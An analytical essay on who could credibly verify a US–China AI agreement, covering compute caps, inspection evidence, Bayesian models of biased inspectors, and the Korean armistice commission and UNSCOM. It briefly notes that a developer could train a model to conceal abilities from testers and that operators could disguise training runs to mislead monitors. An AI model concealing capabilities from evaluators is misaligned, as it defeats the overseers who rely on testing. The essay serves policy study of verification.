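# Outside verifiers for AI arms control: what would make one credible to both the United States and China

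## What an AI agreement would need checked, and why an outsider might do it

Verification in arms control means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. States have set up inspectorates for nuclear material and chemical weapons, but not for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI inspectorate would also have nothing to inspect yet, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have made no agreement that limits how either develops the technology.

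Researchers are working on verification before there is a treaty because governments may not agree to one if they doubt it can be checked. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) starts from that point. President Donald Trump has long insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Someone who believes that can accept a shared limit only with good evidence that China is observing it too, and Beijing would have the same worry about the United States.

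The verifier is the person, body or machine that checks whether a party keeps the agreement and reports the result. The inspected party is the state or company being checked. An outside verifier belongs to neither of the rival governments, which seems an advantage, but each government would still need to know who the verifiers were and have reason to believe they were not working for the other.

### What governments might limit

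An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights through training, in which a program processes enormous amounts of text or other data and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the model's output. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying for the training. Running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference both use processing power, which the field calls "compute". They can also use the same chips, which is much of why verification is difficult.

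The simplest limit to write down is a cap on the size of a training run, measured in arithmetic operations. The size is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40 per cent of that speed, perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If a treaty set the cap at 10^26, an inspector who had counted the chips would know that the site could break it in about a month, but not whether it had, because the same chips could have spent the 90 days running existing models for customers.

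Governments might also restrict automated AI research, in which AI systems design, program and run the experiments that lead to their successors, because progress could outrun anyone's ability to test the results. This looks like the hardest limit to verify, because the work need not include any single large training run. Much of it is inference, in which a model writes code and reads results, mixed with many small experiments. From outside, a data centre doing this work may look like one that sells a coding assistant. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to learn what the staff had asked the model to do, and a company's research plans are among its most closely guarded secrets.

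A limit on releasing dangerous models also raises the question of what a model can do. The United States has some experience with such limits at home. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that the American company Anthropic announced in April that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown flaws in software, and that the company would not release the model publicly. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and a safeguarded version of it. It later lifted the restriction on the safeguarded version, but in July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. A Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, so that request did not give Beijing's experts a chance to test the model.

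Testers with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs, while those with white-box access can also see its weights and inner workings. Black-box testing can miss an ability that nobody thought to ask about, or that the developer trained the model to conceal. White-box access makes this less likely, but it exposes the weights, which the developer most wants to protect. It also can't rule out a missed ability. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings are still inadequate for proving anything reliable to another party.

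Once a developer publishes the weights of an "open-source" model, users can modify it without the developer's knowledge or control, so a check on release has to happen before then. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that nearly all of China's models are open-source, and they expect Beijing to treat pressure on that practice as an attempt to hold back its companies. The same release rule would restrict China more than the United States.

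### What evidence an inspector could use

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists some things that a verifier could establish today or fairly soon: how much compute a party has, how the party divides it between training and inference, where the compute is, where the training data came from, and whether a developer followed its declared safety tests. The board puts most weight on compute. The amount used to train frontier models (its term for the most capable general-purpose ones) has doubled about every six months for a decade. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. A count could therefore begin near the factory, though smugglers could still divert chips before they reach their declared data centres.

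States would already have some information from their national technical means, the satellites, sensors and intelligence they use to watch another state without its help. An analyst can identify a large data centre in satellite images by its long halls, cooling plant and substation. From the electrical equipment, she can estimate how much power the site could draw, and from that, very roughly, how many chips it could hold. But the images do not show what the chips compute.

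A sharper satellite camera would not show what a data centre is computing. The board considers tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips, which would sit inside the data centre and report energy use and communication patterns over time. Even these could not show what the chips were computing, and a satellite would collect far less information. The patterns do offer hints, since a big training run tends to keep thousands of chips working in step while customer traffic rises and falls with the day, but an operator who knew what the inspector was looking for could shape the load to mislead them. Missile silos were easier to monitor by satellite during the Cold War because a silo has hardly any other use.

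To learn the purpose of a computation, an inspector needs the data centre's records. Data centres log which program ran on which chips, when, and with what data, but the inspected party writes these logs. A cryptographic commitment, a short code that the owner hands over in advance, can expose any later change to a log, but it cannot show that the log was true or complete when the owner wrote it. The board would begin with such audit trails and self-reporting because the more sophisticated hardware would take years to install, but it does not regard self-reporting as a substitute for outside oversight.

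It also describes a way to check a developer's notice against a second source. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firm that rents out the computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. The arrangement depends on the firm acting independently, so it would be less effective where the developer owns the data centre or a government has told both the developer and the firm what to report. A developer can also avoid the check by renting capacity in a country outside the scheme.

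An inspector with access to the model's weights could also confirm that the model on sale is the one the testers examined. Staff are another source of evidence, and the board lists whistleblower protection as one of four routes to verification, along with human audits, software and hardware. Whistleblowing is less useful between rival countries because an engineer who describes secret work to a foreign inspector may be committing a crime at home.

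All these sources share a difficulty that the board calls the transparency-security tradeoff. Evidence that proves compliance may also reveal other things, and even a data centre's location or capacity can be strategically sensitive. Harack and colleagues still conclude, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort and some new equipment. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons, where they expect severe political resistance.

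### Who could do the checking

One option is for the United States and China to inspect each other, as American and Soviet inspectors did under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when they visited each other's bases to check that the weapons were gone. A rival's inspectors have a strong motive to look hard, and their own government will tend to believe them. But the host also has a strong motive to keep them out, because inspecting AI can give away more than inspecting missiles did. An inspector who copies a file of weights has the model itself, and one who remembers a good training method may save his country months of work. Any accusations the inspectors make would also come from an interested party.

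An outside body could ease both problems. The host might show its inspectors more than it would show the rival, on condition that they pass on only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the run stayed under the cap. Other countries might take such a finding more seriously than an accusation from Washington or Beijing. But each government would have to trust the outsiders both to keep its secrets and to catch the other side cheating. The outsiders would also need enough skill to catch a first-rate laboratory that is trying to fool them.

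Rivals that cannot agree on a third party might instead rely on hardware they both trust, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board finds hardware especially attractive in that situation. Confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, already makes this possible in a limited way. The developer supplies a model and the evaluator supplies test questions, after both have read the program that will combine them. The chip then runs the program in isolation, and each side learns only the result. The board doubts that this isolation would withstand every state-level attacker. A stronger option is a neutral data centre, a site that both rivals have inspected and trust, where a secret model could be tested before the operators delete it. Harack and colleagues propose combining such a site with narrow-purpose verification devices in ordinary data centres.

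Experts disagree about how soon any of this could work. The most optimistic experts the board found estimated that verification hardware could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. Negotiators therefore have little basis for planning.

Even with machines doing the monitoring, people would still have to examine the devices for hidden "backdoors", an audit the board wants to be multilateral. People would also have to visit when a seal registers a break and decide whether the cause was cheating or a technician's mistake. If the two governments will not take each other's word on such matters, they would again need an outsider, though one who has a smaller job and sees less.

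### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The two governments made little progress in their talks about AI risks before 2026. A meeting in Geneva in May 2024 went badly, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

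In September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, moving "from opaque to more transparency", as Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026) for the Associated Press. The White House fact sheet on the summit announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same but uses "AI" instead of Trump's term. Neither passage defines an incident or sets any limits. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed,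 according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The next round took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). It is not publicly clear whether they did. Just before the meeting, the incident channel was not yet operating, and officials were relying largely on direct contact between senior figures (VOA, 2026, drawing on Reuters).

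At the meeting, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for lasting human control, according to the official account relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ noted that he did not specify the guardrails' content, timetable or method of application.

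According to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), Bessent added that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and to bar AI from taking major military action on its own. This is the closest thing to a limit in the year's record, and it concerns the use of AI rather than its development. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that the governments have yet to settle what counts as a major action or how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement is also close to the military matters where Harack and colleagues expect the most resistance to verification.

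MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stay modest, with regular technical exchanges in which each country adopts safeguards for its own reasons, without bargaining or a binding treaty. That plan needs no verifier, because neither side's restraint depends on the other's. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote and disagree with, would seek agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Those constraints would have to be verified, because each side would be giving up something that the other could secretly keep.

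The dispute over chips makes even a simple count of them harder to negotiate. On 16 November the United States made it harder to use some advanced chips and servers remotely, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, Global Times reported. A census of China's chips would help verify a cap on training, but it would also show the United States where chips were getting past its export controls. China would therefore have reason enough to refuse a census unless an outsider did the counting.

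Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) lists AI regulation among the expected topics, along with trade and Taiwan, but it is thin evidence for the agenda because it is a German investors' page relaying a *South China Morning Post* report. Several suspensions that the two countries' trade truce depends on expire on 10 January 2027.

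## When a suspicious government should believe an inspector's report

*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls each government's doubt that the other would keep its word the "assurance dilemma". An inspector's report helps only if it changes what the suspicious government believes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large a change would be reasonable.

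### What a trusted inspector's report is worth

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is secretly breaking an agreed cap on training runs. Call this starting probability p. If China is cheating, the inspector discovers it with probability d, the detection rate, which is 80 per cent here. If China is complying, the inspector accuses it by mistake with probability f, the false-alarm rate, which is 5 per cent. After a clean report, Washington should put the chance of cheating at

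p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The part before the slash is the chance that China is cheating and the inspector misses it. The part in square brackets is that chance plus the chance that China is complying and the inspector clears it. In 1,000 situations like this one, China would be cheating in 200, and the inspector would miss 40 of those. China would be complying in the other 800, and the inspector would clear it in 760. The inspector would therefore issue 800 clean reports, of which 40 would be wrong, so a clean report should lower Washington's suspicion from 20 per cent to 5 per cent.

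If the inspector accuses China, the probability that China is cheating is pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]. The inspector would accuse China rightly in 160 cases and wrongly in 40, so after an accusation Washington should think it 80 per cent likely that China is cheating. These rates are illustrative, since nobody can measure them for an AI inspectorate that does not exist. For nuclear treaties such as New START, *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* (Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues, 2024) develops a Bayesian framework to quantify how much confidence an inspector's counts deserve.

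A high detection rate is not enough to make an inspector's accusation credible. In 1979 American intelligence agencies rated verification as "high confidence" if it would detect 90 to 100 per cent of violations. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that an inspector who always accuses would score perfectly on that scale. He also explains why reasonable people can read the same report differently. With the rates above, an official who thought the chance of cheating was 5 per cent before an accusation should raise it to only 46 per cent afterwards, and one who started at 50 per cent should raise it to 94 per cent.

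How strongly a government should suspect cheating before it reads the report also depends partly on the inspector, because the other side is less likely to cheat if it expects to be caught. In one of O'Neill's examples, a better monitoring system raises detection from 30 to 76 per cent and halves false alarms from 20 to 10 per cent, which cuts the chance of cheating from 53 to 12 per cent. Because cheating is rarer, the observer should be only 50 per cent sure of a violation when the better system signals one, compared with 63 per cent under the worse system. American officials in the 1980s wanted verification that left as little ambiguity as possible, and by that standard they might have rejected the better system.

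### What suspected bias does to a report

Now suppose Washington also doubts the inspector. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he clears China whatever he finds, and a 70 per cent chance that he is honest and performs at the rates above. If b is the chance that he is biased, the chance of a clean report when China is cheating rises from 1 − d to b + (1 − b)(1 − d), or from 20 per cent to 44 per cent. Out of 1,000 cases, Washington should expect 860 clean reports, 88 of them wrong. A clean report therefore lowers its suspicion only to about 10 per cent.

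Accusations often have to persuade a different audience. Washington might want other countries to join it in sanctions, and some of them may think the inspector works for the Americans. Suppose one of these governments also began by putting the chance of cheating at 20 per cent, but sees a 30 per cent chance that the inspector always accuses China. In 1,000 cases, it should expect 172 true accusations and 268 false ones. After hearing an accusation, it should therefore put the chance of cheating at about 39 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if it trusted the inspector.

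In this example, the same suspicion of bias weakens an accusation more than a clearance. A trusted inspector's accusation is strong evidence because false accusations are rare. Possible bias raises their rate nearly sevenfold, from 5 to 33.5 per cent, but only about doubles the rate of false clearances. The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the inspector detected 99 per cent of violations, false clearances would be rarer than false accusations, and suspected bias would weaken a clearance more. An AI inspectorate would probably miss many violations, since a secret training run can be disguised as ordinary work. Suspected bias would then probably weaken its accusations more than its clearances, as long as it kept false alarms rare.

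The direction of the suspected bias matters too. If an inspector may be biased toward China and always clear it, his accusation against China is as convincing as one from an inspector everybody trusts, because only an honest inspector would make it. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) describes an earlier model by Randall Calvert with a similar result, in which advice against an adviser's known bias is highly informative.

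### One neutral inspector or two partisans

This suggests doing without a neutral inspector. Each government could instead nominate one inspector, and both inspectors would see the same evidence and have to sign any finding. Suppose they visit a Chinese data centre, and everyone assumes that China's nominee will never sign an accusation against China. A clearance then depends on the American nominee. Even if there is a 30 per cent chance that she always accuses, she would sign a clearance only if she were honest, so a clearance should reduce Washington's suspicion to 5 per cent. A clearance from the neutral inspector whom Washington suspected of favouring China could reduce it only to 10 per cent.

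The arrangement works badly when the American nominee finds a violation, because China's nominee refuses to sign and the panel issues no finding. Other governments then have only the American's accusation and, on the same assumption about her, should put the chance of a violation at 39 per cent. Even when China complies, the American nominee would withhold her signature about a third of the time, mostly because she might accuse China whatever she finds. The commission that supervised the 1953 Korean armistice, made up of neutral nations chosen by each side, deadlocked in a similar way.

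A treaty could discourage blocking a report, for instance by requiring a second inspection with wider access after any refusal to sign. It could also give a third inspector the deciding vote, but then both governments would again have to find a neutral inspector they trusted.

### What Kydd's mediators have in common with inspectors

Kydd's 2003 model is about mediation. A government is content with things as they are but does not know whether its opponent will fight to change them. A mediator with some information about the opponent advises the government, which then decides how much to concede. Bigger concessions make war less likely, so a mediator who cares only about avoiding war has a reason to say that the opponent will fight, even when she doubts it. The government knows this and should ignore her. It should believe a mediator's warning only if she is partly on its side and would rather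 it did not concede more than it has to.

Kydd illustrates this with two warnings. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent word to Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade for talks in which the Russians warned Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes his acceptance to Russia's known alignment with Serbia, though he cites another scholar who doubts both the alignment and the importance of the invasion threat.

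Bias has the opposite effect when the mediator's job is to tell each side whether the other is trustworthy. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) finds that a mediator who favours one side, or who wants only cooperation, will be ineffective at this in a single encounter. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), a working paper on the same problem, describes a game in which each side can cooperate or cheat, and each fears that the other would exploit its cooperation. A mediator who wants only cooperation will vouch for both sides regardless of what she knows. One who favours the first side can honestly warn it about the second, but she will tell the second that the first is trustworthy even when she knows it is not. To be honest with both, a mediator must prefer a failed deal to one in which either side exploits the other.

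The two results differ partly because the tasks differ. The 2003 model also left out the mediators who can be honest with both sides, those whose preferred settlement lies between the two sides' positions. The working paper adds that the hope of future work can keep a moderately biased mediator honest if she will lose her position once someone she vouched for cheats.

An inspector who tells Beijing that the United States is keeping to a cap is vouching for the United States, so the later model is the better guide to verification. Under that model, both governments have reason to be wary of an inspectorate that mainly wants to preserve the treaty, because it would tend to clear everyone, like the suspect inspector in the example. Any inspectorate that exists because of a treaty has some interest in the treaty's survival.

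Verification still differs from mediation. Kydd's mediators have no commitment to honesty for its own sake and offer only their word, whereas an inspector can hand over measurements or records. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want evidence that several parties can audit independently, which would make the inspector's motives matter less. But reputation is a weaker safeguard in verification, because an inspector who misses a secret training run may never be found out. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that mediators from democracies risk more by deceiving because their media are more likely to expose it. That might reassure Washington more than Beijing. Even for mediators, Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, calls impartiality one of the most disputed questions in the field.

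### Five tests for a verifier

Both governments would have to ask whether a proposed verifier is independent, competent, able to see enough without giving away secrets, legitimate, and likely to survive a crisis.

A verifier is independent if it would report the same finding whichever side the finding helped. Independence would lower b, the suspected chance of bias. The verifier's nationality, funding and future employment all affect its independence, and so does whether it meets Kydd's condition that it would rather see an agreement fail than help one side cheat the other.

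Competence means a high detection rate and few false alarms against a party trying to deceive the inspector. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that a whole regime is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the easiest route. If a weak part cut the detection rate in the example from 80 per cent to 40 per cent, a clean report from a fully trusted inspector would leave suspicion at 14 per cent, higher than the 10 per cent left by the inspector whom Washington suspected of bias. Governments would also need some reason to believe the claimed rates, such as trials in which the inspectors had to find planted violations.

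The test of access with secrecy requires the verifier to see enough to answer the agreed question while the host protects everything else. The tradeoff between transparency and security makes this test hard to pass. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an AI pause in which monitoring uses resources but does not endanger the host's security, and acknowledges that the model leaves out this security risk. Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that this risk is why arms control is rare.

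For a finding to be legitimate, the governments that would have to act on it need to have accepted, before anyone knows the result, who appoints the inspectors, what counts as a violation and who decides. Otherwise a government that dislikes the result can attack the procedure instead of answering the evidence. These governments also differ in how suspicious they are at the start and how they view the inspector, so a report that convinces the United States may not convince Brazil or India.

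A verifier survives a crisis if it keeps its access, staff and money when the parties quarrel. Its reports also have more suspicion to overcome then. If a confrontation raised Washington's suspicion to 50 per cent before the inspection, a clean report from a trusted inspector would lower it only to 17 per cent, and one from the inspector it suspected of always clearing China only to 31 per cent. Suspending inspections could also use up the time available to respond. In Gan's illustrative model, a country six months behind needs a year to catch up with a leader that has just paused. Two years into the pause, it needs less than six months, because the supply of computing power has kept growing.

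## Korea, 1953: neutral nations chosen by each side

American and Chinese troops fought each other in the Korean War. The armistice that stopped the fighting on 27 July 1953 gave an outside verifier, the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, the job of checking that neither side used the truce to bring in extra troops or weapons. The commander of the United Nations Command, a coalition led by the United States, signed for one side, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders signed for the other. The commission's inspections lasted less than three years.

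### What the commission had to check

*The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (U.S. Forces Korea, 1953) let each side replace its troops and weapons in Korea but not add to them. A soldier could enter only to replace one who had left, and neither side could rotate in more than 35,000 people a month. Each side could bring in combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition only as one-for-one replacements, of the same type and effectiveness, for what it had lost, worn out or used up. All troops and equipment had to pass through ten ports of entry, five in each side's territory. Each side had to report its troop movements daily and every incoming shipment of arms, and inspectors at the ports would compare the reports with what they saw.

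These rules had a gap even as written. Inspectors could count tanks coming in through the ports, but a tank scrapped inside Korea never went out through one, so they had to take the owner's word that it was gone. A cap on AI chips could have the same gap, because an owner might report working chips as broken and import "replacements".

Four senior officers ran the commission. The United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The agreement defined neutral nations as "those nations whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". Poland and Czechoslovakia met that definition, although both were communist allies of the Soviet Union, which backed North Korea.

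Choosing half the members gave each side a reason to accept the commission. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) cites the American scholar Fred Iklé, who wrote that during the negotiations the United States regarded the commission as essential to preventing a North Korean build-up. James Lee, a former adviser to the United Nations Command, says that North Korea and China proposed the commission as a substitute for inspection by the two armies themselves.

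The commission had 20 inspection teams, ten stationed at the ports and ten mobile teams for investigating reported violations elsewhere. The nations nominated by each side supplied half of every team, and even a sub-team of two had one officer from each half. The commission could act whenever equal numbers from the two halves were present, but nobody could break a tie. If the members of a team disagreed, they could report individually, but such reports counted as "information only". Findings went to the Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side, no chairman, and instructions to settle violations by negotiation.

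### How inspections produced no findings

The inspectors depended on their hosts from the start. The local commander supplied drivers, interpreters and communications as required, and the teams travelled to the ports on agreed routes. Poland and Czechoslovakia each sent about 300 people so that they could run their own supplies and communications. Sweden sent 75 and Switzerland 96, and both relied on the hosts for these services.

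In the North, according to a Swiss officer whom Jonsson cites, inspectors had to give two hours' notice and could check only the transports the authorities had announced. They could not see original documents. At Manpo, a railway town on the Chinese border, they checked about four trains a week, and the loads always matched the North Korean figures. These matches could not show whether the authorities had left out other trains. In November 1953 the head of the Swedish delegation, Sven Grafström, inspected the stations at Sinuiju with a party of about 30 and found boxes of apples and some scrap. A Swiss officer's account made the teams' work in the North look close to a farce, according to the summary of a July 1954 letter in Dodis' *Schweiz. Delegation in der Neutralen Kommission für die Überwachung des Waffenstillstandes*, a listing of Swiss diplomatic papers.

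Lee, who had worked for one of the parties, says there was "strong evidence" that North Korea brought in weapons and aircraft away from the agreed ports. North Korea maintained that it had imported none. Jonsson reports that American officials who wanted to renounce the weapons clause found the violations difficult to prove.

The mobile teams could have looked outside the ports. On 12 October 1953 the United Nations Command asked the commission to send a team to Uiju airfield in the North, because the Command had intelligence that North Korea had secretly brought in jet fighters in containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members refused, arguing that one side could reject such a visit, although the agreement let either side request one. They then claimed the request contained a formal error, but it did not. When the team went, it inspected the airfield but not its surroundings, and found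 no fighters in containers.

The argument moved on to whether fighter aircraft at the base had been there during the war or had arrived after the armistice. The Swiss member asked for the base's flight records, which could have settled the question, but the commander refused to show them. Half the commission was willing to do without the records, and the Czechoslovak members proposed a joint report stating that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign it, so the commission sent no report.

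In August 1953 the communist side asked for a team to visit three prisoner-of-war camps in the South, where it said the United Nations Command was obstructing North Korean Red Cross workers. The members could not agree on what the investigation had shown, so that case also ended without a joint report.

Like the two partisan inspectors in the earlier example, the members could block a finding. They could also delay the decision to inspect, which was worse because it gave the host time to move the evidence, whereas a disputed report at least leaves governments some evidence to argue over. Only four of the ten mobile teams went into action in 1953, and the total was later cut from ten to six on a Swiss proposal. In February 1954 the Swedish representative asked his colleagues whether a mobile team should go to the North only if North Korea admitted a violation.

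Jonsson draws mostly on Swiss, Swedish and South Korean accounts and on Lee, so the Polish and Czechoslovak members' own reasons are largely missing. But the Swiss and Swedes complained about the United Nations Command too. In 1953 Grafström found the Command careless with its reports on weapons shipments. From April 1954 inspectors in the South also lost access to original documents and had to apply before they could check troop rotations.

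South Korea's government, which had not signed the armistice, considered the commission biased. Around New Year 1955 its police chief urged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave because he could not guarantee their safety. That August, railway workers and war veterans tried to storm the inspectors' compound at Inchon, and American troops held them off with tear gas. From October the South pressed harder to abolish the commission, with fierce attacks on the two communist delegations, according to von Graffenried's *Bericht über die Tätigkeit der Schweizerdelegation in der Neutralen Überwachungskommission* (1956).

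The next head of the Swiss delegation, Real, thought the worst obstacles to inspection in the ports were now in the South. His final report, *Tätigkeit der schweizerischen Delegation in der Neutralen Überwachungskommission in Korea, Februar-September 1956* (Real 2023), describes security measures that had almost stopped the inspectors' work. The Americans had handed much of the running of the ports to South Korean services, and they sometimes offered inspectors a view from a helicopter instead of a check on the ground. Real's criticism is more convincing than a Polish officer's would be, because the United Nations Command had nominated Switzerland. He noticed that the Poles and Czechoslovaks hardly tried to exploit the problem, and supposed that they wanted above all to preserve the commission.

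Real also found them insisting that inspectors in the North physically check every announced transport, while inspectors in the South often checked only the paperwork. He suspected that they wanted to make the northern inspections look more effective, so he told his own officers to use paper checks in the North as well. This made inspections in the two halves more equal, but by weakening those in the North.

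### The end of inspections and of the weapons clause

Sweden and Switzerland had wanted to leave or shrink the commission long before it stopped inspecting. By April 1954 a Swedish general, Paul Mohn, was calling for its abolition, and in December Sweden's ambassador told the United Nations that the inspectors could not do their job. But both governments feared that leaving on American terms would damage their relations with China and the Soviet Union. In early 1956 they were negotiating to withdraw the port teams, and Washington was pressing them to hurry. They felt they could not act if they appeared to be under duress, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea*.

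On 31 May 1956 General Robert Gard, the United Nations Command's chief delegate, announced that the Command was suspending the commission's activities in South Korea. He blamed North Korean violations and obstruction by the Polish and Czechoslovak members. He said the North had filed 162 reports on combat material, none mentioning aircraft, while his own command had filed 1,969 in the same period. He claimed that his side had cooperated fully and did not mention its own restrictions. Real observed that most of the incidents Gard held against the two delegations happened before the autumn of 1955. He thought the decision stemmed mainly from worry about northern rearmament, but also from South Korean pressure and impatience with the slow diplomacy.

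The commission tried to arrange a withdrawal that both sides would accept, but the two sides could not agree on terms. On the evening of 8 June, Gard wrote that the suspension would take effect the next day. The members met after midnight and recalled all their teams, from the North as well as the South.

The armistice allowed amendments only by mutual agreement, and Jonsson considers the suspension a violation. The command defended it to the United Nations as a "remedial step" by one party to a contract while the other was in default, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. Real concluded that the commission had no authority to judge this defence and probably lacked the evidence. A verifier with a better record of what had entered the North could have helped other governments decide whether the American defence had merit.

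The suspension left the ban on new weapons in force, but the United Nations Command renounced the ban as well on 21 June 1957. It said it would not observe the ban until the military balance was restored and the North had shown that it meant to keep the armistice. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had already said the United States would bring atomic warheads to South Korea. North Korea and China called the Command's declaration invalid and accused the Americans of turning the South into a nuclear base. American nuclear-armed Honest John missiles and atomic cannons arrived in January 1958.

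The command had itself announced its decision to stop observing the clause, so nobody needed an inspector to discover it, but the commission still could not agree on a response. The Polish and Czechoslovak members wanted it to condemn the Americans. The Swedish and Swiss members answered that the matter was outside the commission's mandate and that a neutral body could not act without unity.

### The commission against the five tests

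The commission as a whole had little independence, but some members followed their nominators more closely than others. Sweden and Switzerland resisted American pressure to withdraw, and Real criticized American conduct in the ports. The Polish and Czechoslovak delegations consistently protected North Korea in the cases Jonsson describes. After communist rule ended in both countries, North Korea dissolved the Czechoslovak delegation in 1993 and forced the Poles out of the North in 1995, which suggests that it had valued their alignment. A country that Beijing or Washington nominated to an AI inspectorate could also change its government or its allies during a long agreement.

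Grafström estimated that effective control would take at least a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five. With so few sites, even able officers caught only a small share of violations. If they had caught, say, 5 per cent and never made a false accusation, a government that saw a 20 per cent chance of cheating would still have seen a chance of about 19 per cent after a clean report.

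Inspectors had poor access in both halves of the country, but even with better access, the armistice's protection for secrets would have caused trouble. They had to establish that a replacement weapon was no more effective than the old one, but they could not examine its secret design or characteristics. If a new aircraft looked like its predecessor, they might have been unable to follow both rules. An inspector checking whether an AI model exceeds an agreed capability would face the same conflict if the model could not be tested. The Americans also accused the Polish and Czechoslovak teams of spying in the South, a risk that the rule protecting weapon designs did not address.

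The commission looked more legitimate on paper because both sides had signed its mandate and chosen its members. But South Korea, where half the port teams worked, had accepted neither the mandate nor the members. The armistice also gave no method for deciding a disputed violation. When the neutral nations disagreed, the dispute passed to another body that was also split equally between the two armies.

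The commission continued after its inspections ended. The Swiss delegation immediately shrank from 96 people to 14, and the remaining staff compiled whatever figures the two sides chose to send them. By 1958 a Swiss delegate questioned whether a merely symbolic body should continue, while Swedish officers reported that both sides valued it as a restraint on a new war. Jonsson agrees that the commission's presence helped keep the peace. He also notes that the South began to appreciate the commission after it stopped obstructing rearmament.

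## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: inspectors on loan from governments

Inspectors in Korea could visit few places and agree on little. In Iraq, the UN gave inspectors much stronger rights and a chairman who reported directly to the Security Council. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with nuclear weapons.

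### Strong rights and borrowed resources

UNSCOM's inspectors could enter any site without notice, copy any document, interview staff, take samples out of the country and install monitoring equipment. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, writes that Iraq first rejected these rules and accepted them only under heavy pressure, including an implicit threat of renewed attack. Nobody could force the United States or China to accept such rules.

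The commission spent about $25–30 million a year, and governments lent it aircraft, equipment and experts worth roughly twice that, according to the United Nations. More than 1,000 people from over 40 countries served on its teams. Many of the experts came from national defence laboratories, because few people elsewhere know what a disguised weapons plant looks like. An AI inspectorate might have to recruit from leading AI companies for the same reason.

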